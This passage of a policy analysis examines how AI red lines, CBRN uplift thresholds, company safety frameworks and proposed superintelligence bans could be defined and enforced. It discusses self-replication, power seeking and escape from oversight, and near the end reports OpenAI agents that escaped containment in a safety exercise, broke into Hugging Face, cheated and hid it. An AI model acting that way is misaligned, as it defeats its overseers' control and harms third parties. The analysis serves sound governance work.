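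The EU's list is weak because it can only forbid misuses that its drafters thought of. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act's limits on manipulative and exploitative uses cover narrowly defined misuse, and don't require organisations that deploy AI to anticipate new malicious applications, such as an agent hijacked to act beyond its intended scope. Loss of control is even harder to cover, because if a system copies itself to an outside server without instructions, its users may not have done anything forbidden. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce such risks, but leaves the capability itself legal.

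A treaty on the campaign's six concerns would also leave out eight practices that the EU already prohibits, including scraping facial images and live biometric identification, although the Global Call does list mass surveillance among its examples. Schwab and colleagues describe these eight as the core of the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample. The eight practices match the human rights domain from the London workshop. Negotiators will have few national laws to copy if they start from the most feared dangers, but a treaty based on existing laws would mostly cover surveillance and manipulation.

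Strict wording has not led to strict enforcement either. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions in the study, which are the closest to red lines in form, 27 include no way to detect a breach. Most are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints. Conditional bans more often include a way to detect breaches because they tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

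### The Beijing lines against three criteria

In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors propose three criteria for a good red line. It should be clear, describing the forbidden behaviour well enough for someone to measure it. A violation should be obviously unacceptable, meaning that it does severe harm and plainly offends social norms. The line should also be universal, applying in the same way across contexts, countries and times. The article tests a few of its own nine examples against these criteria and finds that some fail. Defamation law, for example, differs from country to country. Most of the verdicts below come from applying the criteria to the wording of the Beijing statement.

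| Beijing line | Clear? | Obviously unacceptable? | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copying yes, improvement no | Arguable | Yes |
| Power seeking | No | Only in extreme cases | No |
| Assisting weapon development | No | Yes | Yes for biological and chemical weapons, no for nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | Yes | No |
| Deception | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the criteria for a red line, clarity rules out the most candidates. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* observes that self-copying is the easiest to define because it involves identifiable actions, and a second working copy of the system either exists or does not. Self-improvement is much harder to define, since developers already use AI to help train AI and the process has no natural starting point. Participants in The Future Society's workshop expected any limit on it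 to be arbitrary and contentious. On weapons, the Forum acknowledges that a ban on advice is difficult to define, because the value of advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. A paragraph on growing bacteria may be useless to a schoolteacher but give a microbiologist the one step they lack.

The cyberattack line is partly clear. Breaking into a computer without permission is a recognisable act, and the Forum's version forbids it. The Beijing scientists added a minimum of "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", so a tester who watches a model break into a practice network has to estimate what the attack would have cost a real company. The deception line covers lies about whether a system would or could cross the other four lines, so any vagueness in those carries over. Violations are also hard to detect, because a successful deception hides the evidence that it happened.

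Most of the lines do better on unacceptability. Hardly anyone defends helping a terrorist with nerve gas. Self-copying is less certain, because data centres routinely copy software, and a model that copies itself inside a sealed test environment has harmed nobody. The risk that such a system could escape and cause harm is a good reason to forbid self-copying, but it is not the obvious, severe harm that the criterion requires. Power seeking is also less certain, because it ranges from seizing a power station to renting an extra server for a customer's project.

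A red line that applies to everyone causes trouble wherever states want an exception for themselves. Intelligence services break into foreign computers, and security firms break into their clients' computers with permission. The Forum's version forbids only *unauthorised* access, so it permits the security firms' work, while the Beijing version forbids the ability itself and would ban their tools. Nearly every state has renounced biological and chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers employ people to design warheads. The Forum's line covers only help to malicious actors, but the Beijing line covers help to any "actors", so a government weapons laboratory would cross it by using a model good enough to help design warheads.

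None of the Beijing red lines passes all three tests as written. A rule against unauthorised copying comes closest, and a drafter could get it by deleting self-improvement from the first red line. But self-improvement worries many of the same scientists at least as much as copying does.

### The case for a short text

The organisers of both 2025 appeals knew that their texts were imprecise. The Global Call's organisers want specialists in each field to help write the detailed proposals. They point to the OPCW, whose March 2026 report begins to list ways of misusing AI to make chemical weapons.

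Max Tegmark said the vagueness of the superintelligence statement "was not a bug, but a feature" in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate hosted by Liron Shapira with a sharp critic of the statement. By his account, people first agreed that child pornography should be illegal, and this created the political will for experts to define "child" and "pornography". A campaign that had to settle those definitions first might never have started.

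The breadth of the coalition partly supports him. Tegmark said the early signatories had many different reasons for signing. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders disliked the prospect of workers living on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. A definition of superintelligence built around military danger or jobs alone might have lost some of these supporters. The AI Safety Newsletter argued that this breadth answers critics who used to dismiss the subject for lack of mainstream support.

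Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, thinks the statement is meant to create common knowledge, so that people who oppose building superintelligence under present conditions can see how many others do. He compares it with two earlier statements. The institute's letter of March 2023 asked for something specific, a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz declined to sign it, and writes that opponents have since used it to mock anyone who raises the dangers of advanced AI, as if they all wanted that pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. That sentence didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything, which may explain its success as much as its lack of detail does.

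Some argue that precision can also do harm. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) complained that a red line that is easy to measure may no longer track the danger. Participants in The Future Society's workshop had a related worry about manipulation, where the harm builds slowly and differs from person to person. Several said that governments may never act if they wait for the "quantifiable evidence" that companies ask for.

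### The case against it

Press criticism of the Global Call began with its lack of content. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* pointed out that the organisers offer only examples of red lines and three pillars for an eventual treaty: a list of prohibitions, a way to verify them and an independent body to oversee them. Governments are left to agree on everything else, which the article called "kinda the hard part".

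Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has made the fullest case against the superintelligence statement. In the Shapira debate he began by arguing that a ban would need a law that defines superintelligence, and he thinks any workable definition would also forbid things people want. His example was a system that has solved the great open problems of mathematics, reasons about law better than any lawyer, writes better code than any programmer and speeds up AI research. Many definitions of superintelligence would include such a system, which he expected by about 2030 and did not think would have to be dangerous.

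His next objection concerns the condition for lifting the ban. He argued that researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, and that whoever got permission to do so would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as a cartel of governments. By Mowshowitz's account, Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built, because his objection was to the "until proven safe" clause. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, who had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

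Ball also distrusts what a broad coalition would do with a broad mandate. He said he would oppose a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. But the outcomes would not worry him, because he expects the justices to vote no every time. He worries more about a panel of unions and other interested groups told to consider harm in general, which might block a beneficial model because it would eliminate jobs. Tegmark counts the coalition's variety of motives as a strength, but Ball expects it to lead a regulator to stretch its powers.

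The signatories had several answers. Tegmark compared the statement with the campaign against child labour, which did not have to define "child" or "labour" before it called for a ban. Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to carry out, and his argument is stronger here. Legislators could settle on an age because everyone already agreed on how to count years, but there is no agreed scale of intelligence on which to set a limit. The writer Scott Alexander defended stating values before there is a plan, and asked why even the implementation Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz rejected the choice Ball seemed to offer between building superintelligence as soon as possible and handing unchecked power to a global authority, writing that opposing one does not commit anybody to the other.

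In the debate, Tegmark mainly replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Instead, companies would have to satisfy an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that a powerful system would not, for instance, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime, which the statement does not call for. He said he would be open, depending on the details, to asking laboratories for guarantees based on tests of their models, and that such a proposal would not have provoked him as the statement did. More precise wording might therefore have won over at least one influential critic, but perhaps lost signatories who want an outright ban.

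The campaigners are right to begin with a short text, which can show politicians that a demand has support and can't reasonably be expected to read like a statute. But their critics are right that the details must eventually be settled, because people who sign the same sentence have not agreed on a rule, and governments that fill in the details separately tend to fill them in differently. Schwab and colleagues found four versions of the rule against losing control of AI, no two of which share a threshold or a trigger. Ethics principles in the Emirates say that AI should not hurt or deceive people on its own initiative, and an assessment framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, while the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances.

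*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that drafters can turn a phrase into a rule by marking out conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely not, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. It applies this method to power seeking. An AI system that answers a question persuasively gains a little influence, and one that obtains more computing power to finish a user's task gains resources, yet neither seems sinister. The post proposes to forbid any action that gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", perhaps with a list of special cases. This improves on "unduly increase its power" because it describes something a tester could look for. But it would also forbid an assistant from installing useful software at its owner's request, unless the list made an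 exception, and someone would still have to decide how much is substantial.

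## Turning a dangerous capability into a measurable threshold

The scientists who signed the Beijing statement want to forbid AI systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. Before inspectors can apply those words, someone has to decide which actors they cover, what task the actors are attempting, what they could have done without AI, how to score their success, and how large an increase is substantial. The phrase "meaningful uplift", common in discussions of biological weapons, leaves the same questions unanswered, so two inspectors could test the same model, agree on every result and still disagree about whether it had crossed the line. In a September 2026 paper that draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues accept that the phrase describes a real danger but find that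 it lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

### Five decisions behind one number

How much advice helps depends on what the user already knows, so an uplift rule has to specify which users it covers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on people with a little scientific training. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The biology volunteers needed at least one college-level course in a subject like microbiology, but could not have a life sciences degree. A rule based on such people will miss a model that helps only experts.

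The drafter also has to say which task counts. An attacker must obtain materials, produce the agent, turn it into a weapon, release it and avoid being caught, and a model may help with only some of these steps. The drafter must also set a minimum level of harm. Gupta and colleagues considered only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the first two minimums but not OpenAI's.

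Uplift is measured against what people can do without the AI system, so its size depends on which other tools they may use. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group the internet and a traditional search engine. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. These baselines are becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI spreads into ordinary work, data on attacks carried out without it will become scarce, and that researchers may be able to estimate uplift only by recruiting volunteers and withholding AI from half of them. Volunteers in the group without AI may still have learned biology from a chatbot before the study.

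A regulator could instead compare each new model with the best one already on the market. This would measure what each release adds, but it could miss a large increase made in small steps. If five successive models each raised people's success rate by four percentage points over the one before, none would cross a ten-point threshold, although together they would have added twenty points.

Evaluators must next decide how to score success. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make anthrax, so they use substitutes, such as written plans that experts grade or laboratory work on harmless organisms. Many tests involve no human users. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several from the safety document OpenAI published with its GPT-6.2 models. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis, and testers check its answers against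 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it plans changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Neither test compares people who have the model with people who don't, so neither measures uplift.

That leaves the size of the increase, which involves both a choice of unit and a choice about how much uncertainty to accept.

### A hypothetical trial

Suppose a regulator recruits 100 people with some training in biology and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon. Half may use the internet, and the other half may also use an AI model. Ten people succeed without the model and 18 succeed with it, so the success rate rises from 20% to 36%, a gain of 16 percentage points.

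If the legal threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points, the model appears to have crossed it by raising the success rate from 20% to 36%. It has not crossed a threshold set at double the unaided rate, because 36% is only 1.8 times 20%. Neither measure suits every task. If only 1% of people succeed unaided, a model could multiply that rate by five and still add only 4 points. If 60% succeed unaided, no model could double the rate, because it cannot exceed 100%.

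Chance matters as well, because a different 100 volunteers would have produced somewhat different results. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 trials. For a difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* people in each group, the usual approximation is:

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

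In this trial, that gives 16 points plus or minus about 17, or roughly −1 to 33, so the model might not help at all or might add three times the permitted gain.

The interval is so wide that the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. It extends from below 10 points to far above 10, so a regulator could not show that the true gain exceeds 10 points, and a developer could not show that it is under 10. The model would therefore stay on the market if the law placed the burden on the regulator, but not if it placed the burden on the developer, as the Beijing signatories would require.

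The regulator could narrow the interval to plus or minus 5 points by testing about 600 volunteers in each group, twelve times as many as before. If the success rates stayed the same, the interval would run from about 11 to 21 points, and the model would clearly have crossed the 10-point line. But the regulator still could not tell whether the model had doubled the success rate, because the estimated ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.2. The regulator would also have tested only one model on one task.

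A clause that contained all five decisions might prohibit the release of any model that helps people complete a named reference task at a rate at least 10 percentage points above that of similar people using only a search engine. Both groups would have taken one college biology course but hold no degree in the subject, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference would have to be above zero. The model in the small trial would not be banned under this clause, by a margin of about one point. A legislator who disliked that result could require developers to run larger trials, or put the burden of proof on them, but would have to write that into the clause.

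### What a real trial found

Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon or the firm Nemesys Insights, set out their criteria and then ran a trial covering all four kinds of weapon. They gave each volunteer a weapon type, an agent, a target and the life story of a fictional attacker, and asked for a plan covering the remaining steps. One group planned without the AI model, then revised its plans with the model on a second day. Another planned only without the model, and a third had it from the start. This design let the researchers estimate how much the model helped people starting from nothing and how much it helped people improve an existing plan.

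Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They scored each step for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale, and estimated the chance that the step would work, that the weapon would reach its target and cause mass casualties. A separate panel judged operational matters, such as how likely security forces were to stop the plot. An increase counted as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

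Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. But by one of their measures, plans made with the model contained expert-level instructions in the other domains too. A threshold based on the quality of instructions would therefore have been stricter than one based on uplift. The results presumably differed because volunteers without the model could find much of the same information, or because good instructions did not lead to much better plans.

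The biological result is only weakly reassuring. The volunteers wrote plans but never had to make anything, so the trial could not show whether the model would help someone whose cell culture keeps dying. The experts' percentages are also judgements about attacks that nobody carried out. In the test of revised plans, no group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of any improvement could have come from the extra time.

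Gupta and colleagues contrast their trial with an earlier one by the RAND Corporation, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about 64% of trials). With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues also note that OpenAI and Anthropic relied in earlier assessments on the judgement of expert testers, without control groups or statistical thresholds fixed in advance.

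### From uplift to risk

A government could not predict the number of attacks from even a perfect uplift trial. Jackson and colleagues treat a model's capability as a source of risk, and whether it leads to harm depends on who uses it and what defences they meet. They review modelling of AI-assisted cyberattacks that separates four quantities AI could change: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage done. Uplift trials usually measure only the chance of success.

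Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. If AI doubles both the number of groups and their chance of success, the expected number quadruples to 0.4, but a trial would show only that each group's chance had risen from 1% to 2%.

Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of combining such quantities. In the scenario method, analysts break an attack into steps and use historical data to set a starting probability for each. Experts then estimate how a model's test scores would change those probabilities, and a computer simulates the scenario many times to produce a range of expected damage. The second method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and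 its result could trigger a pause or an audit. But it cannot represent feedback loops without extensions, and the number of probabilities that experts must supply can grow exponentially as the diagram gets larger.

Either method would let a legislator set a limit on expected harm, which is closer to what the public cares about than a score in a trial. The paper, whose authors include developers of both methods, treats the choice between them as unresolved. Both would rely heavily on expert judgement, because catastrophic attacks are rare and incident reports seldom record whether AI played a part. Such estimates are better suited to choosing a limit than to proving that a company has exceeded it, because an inspector can repeat a trial but has no comparable way to check an expert's estimate of how many terrorists will try to make a weapon next year.

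### The companies' lines for biological weapons

Governments endorsed AI companies' use of capability thresholds at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to define the point at which a risk from their models would be intolerable unless they reduced it. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union backed a parallel ministerial statement. The idea is slightly older than these two texts, which Jackson and colleagues treat as the start of AI threshold-setting. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, says in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published its first policy that September, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit.

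The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite the Seoul commitments as evidence that major companies accept the need for red lines, and they want all advanced AI providers to be accountable to "shared thresholds". But the companies promised in Seoul only to set thresholds, not to agree on the same ones. The wording differs between OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). All three companies group biological weapons with chemical ones, and Google DeepMind adds radiological and nuclear weapons.

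| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What help counts | Compared with | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" them "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | Keep or strengthen existing filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A "well-resourced team" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that limits development of new weapons | The best AI models of 2023 | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers |
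| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors with a basic relevant background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Stronger security; safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat "without human intervention" | Not stated | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
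| Google DeepMind, tracked level | "low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift creating "material risk" of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | No generative AI | Assess the remaining risk and reduce it to an acceptable level before external release |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI | The same, plus a written safety case and a recommended level of security |

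None of these thresholds quantifies the uplift. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic does give rough figures for the people involved in its novel-weapons threshold. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and the expertise it lacks might belong to only a few hundred people worldwide. The weapon would have to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

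The same model could therefore cross one company's line and not another's. Suppose it can help a biology student grow a known pathogen but not spread it. OpenAI's High threshold covers creating the threat, so the model would cross it. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires help to "create/obtain *and* deploy" them, so on a literal reading the model would stay below it. The answer at Google DeepMind would depend on whether assessors thought the student's progress made a severe attack more likely.

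Suppose that a model enables one of the world's leading virologists to design a new pathogen, but could not fill that role on a team without such an expert. The model would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, and development would have to stop, but it would not meet Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which depends on the model taking the specialist's place. If the virologist worked in a well-funded state laboratory, the case would also fall outside Google DeepMind's threshold, which covers only actors with low to medium resources.

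A model could also cross Google DeepMind's threshold without crossing Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anthropic and OpenAI consider how much a model helps a given kind of person, while Google DeepMind counts expected harm, which is probability multiplied by damage. A model that barely improved any one person's chances of causing harm could still add a great deal of expected harm if hundreds of millions of people used it.

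Coverage is even less consistent for radiological weapons, the one domain in which Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift. Google DeepMind's thresholds include them, Anthropic's two weapons thresholds do not, and OpenAI lists radiological threats as a subject for further research without setting a threshold.

In most of these policies, a company whose model crosses a threshold may go on developing it, and may usually release it once the safeguards are in place. Only OpenAI's Critical level stops development, and only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to promise more, since its first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the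 whole industry, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Google DeepMind's threshold has a fixed baseline, but the company reasons in a similar way when it decides whether a model above the threshold is safe to release, since it may consider whether rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

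A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to match more closely the danger it had in mind. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI had already predicted that upcoming models would reach its High level in biology, but its first serious difficulty with a Critical level came in cybersecurity. In August 2026, it concluded that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached that level. OpenAI paused work on Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the threshold did affect what the company built.

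OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it set out. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These were good reasons to update the policy, but they arose just as it was starting to constrain the company. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI's own leadership approves or rejects its safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

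## Writing a superintelligence ban into law

A company cannot rewrite a statute when a model gets close to the limit, as it can with its own thresholds. In September 2026 politicians in London and Washington introduced bills that would make it a serious crime to build a superintelligence. Neither is likely to become law soon, but their drafters had to decide what counts as a superintelligence and what a prosecutor must prove about somebody accused of building one. The Statement on Superintelligence had left both questions open.

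### Competing definitions

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would only have to meet one of them. The first covers any AI system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to have them. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

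The performance definition had narrowed by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system must now beat human performance in *most* domains or tasks. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also describes a system that exceeds human ability and doesn't mention one that only matches it. A system that equalled people at every kind of office work but surpassed them at none would meet the performance definition in the summary but not the one in the bill. The danger definition broadened slightly and now includes destroying humanity as well as disempowering it.

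An earlier bill, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence more narrowly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It would not ban superintelligence. To meet the bill's definition, a system must be able to work alone for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people in most domains, and be able to change itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

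Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence without reference to human performance. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September, but the government will not back it, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

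That wording comes from the campaign's full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which also sets out the offences, powers and penalties. The definition in the bill that Sobel introduced, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs from the draft in using "its capability" instead of "its capabilities", which is unlikely to change how a court would read it.

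Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a different legal definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a system must be able to do all three. A system that could cripple the British police but had no effect abroad might count as a superintelligence under the bill but not under the amendment.

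Definitions based on performance are easier to test, because examiners can set tasks and compare the results with people's. But they cover harmless systems as well as dangerous ones. Dean Ball raised this objection with the example of an AI that was brilliant at mathematics and law but threatened nobody. The UK definition largely meets his objection, because it would allow a system that solved every open problem in mathematics if that system could not defeat the security services. However, a prosecutor would have to show what a system could do to an army or a police force without letting it try.

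### How a leading model would fare

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on sale in November 2026, shows how much a ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which people can solve every environment, it scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). METR reported the same month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

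The research group Epoch AI got a much less favorable result when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it graded their output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

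| Definition | Does GPT-6.2 Astra meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, preamble: significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No | Epoch AI's staff did better on their own tasks |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, performance: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Probably, if the comparison is with an average adult | Which humans, and how many domains make a broad range |
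| Sanders–Casar bill, performance: beats humans in most domains or tasks | Unclear | Which humans, and who lists the domains |
| Sanders–Casar bill, danger: could destroy or disempower humanity | No evidence that it does | A test that nobody could run safely |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: long independent work, human-level ability in most domains and possible escape from control through self-modification | Unclear | The human comparison, and what counts as a plausible escape |
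| UK bill: could seriously damage national security by getting the better of the authorities | Probably not | How much of this a system could do through hacking alone |
| UK amendment: could compromise security, escape oversight and upend international stability | No evidence that it does | Whether one system can do all three |

Epoch AI's study shows that GPT-6.2 Astra does not meet the preamble's definition, because an AI that outperformed everybody at essentially everything would not fail every task that one small organisation set. The study is much weaker evidence that the model falls short of the Sanders–Casar definition. Most people would also fail Epoch AI's standard for its staff, so a model can fail it and still do the work better than most people. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

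None of the reported definitions specifies which humans a model must be compared with. Suppose a court adopts a list of 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 80 of them, the average professional at 45 and the best specialist at 10. The model beats humans at most tasks only if it is compared with the average adult. The court must also decide which tasks to list. A model that is weak at original research will do well if half the tasks are mathematics and programming, but badly if half are taken from the work done at offices like Epoch AI's.

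The phrase "can easily be modified" in the summary makes the result even less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by almost 30 points when only the test set-up changed. A developer could therefore comply on the day of release and have an illegal system a month later, after a customer connected it to better tools. The phrase prevents a company from evading the ban by selling a superintelligence with one component missing, but "easily" does not specify how much work the customer must do.

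Such gaps matter more in a criminal law than in a company's safety policy. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal offence in favour of the accused. Under either system, an AI company would have a strong argument if the government prosecuted it under a law that banned exceeding "human" performance but didn't specify which humans.

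The danger definitions raise a different problem. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents that escaped containment during a safety exercise and were looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. This is evidence that such agents can circumvent some human controls, but it doesn't show that they could defeat a police force or an army.

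But a prosecutor under the UK bill would not have to prove that an AI could defeat an army. "Circumvent" is a low bar, because even a burglar who wears gloves circumvents the police to some extent, and "or" means that circumventing one authority is enough. The phrase "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" is what limits the definition. The bill also does not require a superintelligence to act independently, although it does require this of the lesser skills it lists as warning signs. A court might therefore have to decide whether a hacking program is a superintelligence if it does serious damage only when foreign spies use it.

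### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for all AI

While Congress was considering how to define superintelligence, President Trump began using the word for AI in general. He announced at the United Nations that he would do so because "artificial" made AI "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the next day. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

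The order would not widen the Sanders–Casar ban, because courts apply a statute's own definition whatever the president calls the technology. It would make "superintelligence" ambiguous in texts that don't define the word, such as the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. If a treaty prohibited "superintelligence" without defining it, an American official could read the treaty as banning spam filters, or as banning nothing because the term had lost its meaning. Negotiators would need to define the word in the treaty and probably keep "artificial" in front of it.

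Pollsters face the same difficulty. If people hear the president call the software on their phones "superintelligence," a survey on whether they accept the development of superintelligence will measure their views on something other than what the Statement's signatories meant.

### Proving the crime in time

A law that punished people only after they had built a superintelligence would be of little use, because any system that meets the UK definition can outmatch at least one of the authorities that would have to arrest its makers or seize its servers. Sanders and Casar want their new federal agency to supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, which assumes that the system will not prevent it. Legislators therefore have to create offences that people commit before a superintelligence exists. Drink-driving laws work this way. Police can act before a crash, and because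 the law sets a blood alcohol limit, they don't have to prove that a particular driver was about to have one.

Laws against attempts would not fill the gap. Several companies openly aim to build superintelligence, but they intend it to be safe, so a company charged under the UK definition could reply that it never meant to build anything capable of defeating the police. The draft therefore also restricts precursors, which are resources, skills and lines of research that lead towards the forbidden system.

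| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Countable inputs essential to building a superintelligence; the minister must list computing power | Designated suppliers record who receives how much and for what purpose, and report to the minister; every supplier must report suspected offences |
| Skills | AI abilities whose growth suggests that a superintelligence is near | Developers take prescribed precautions to avoid improving them |
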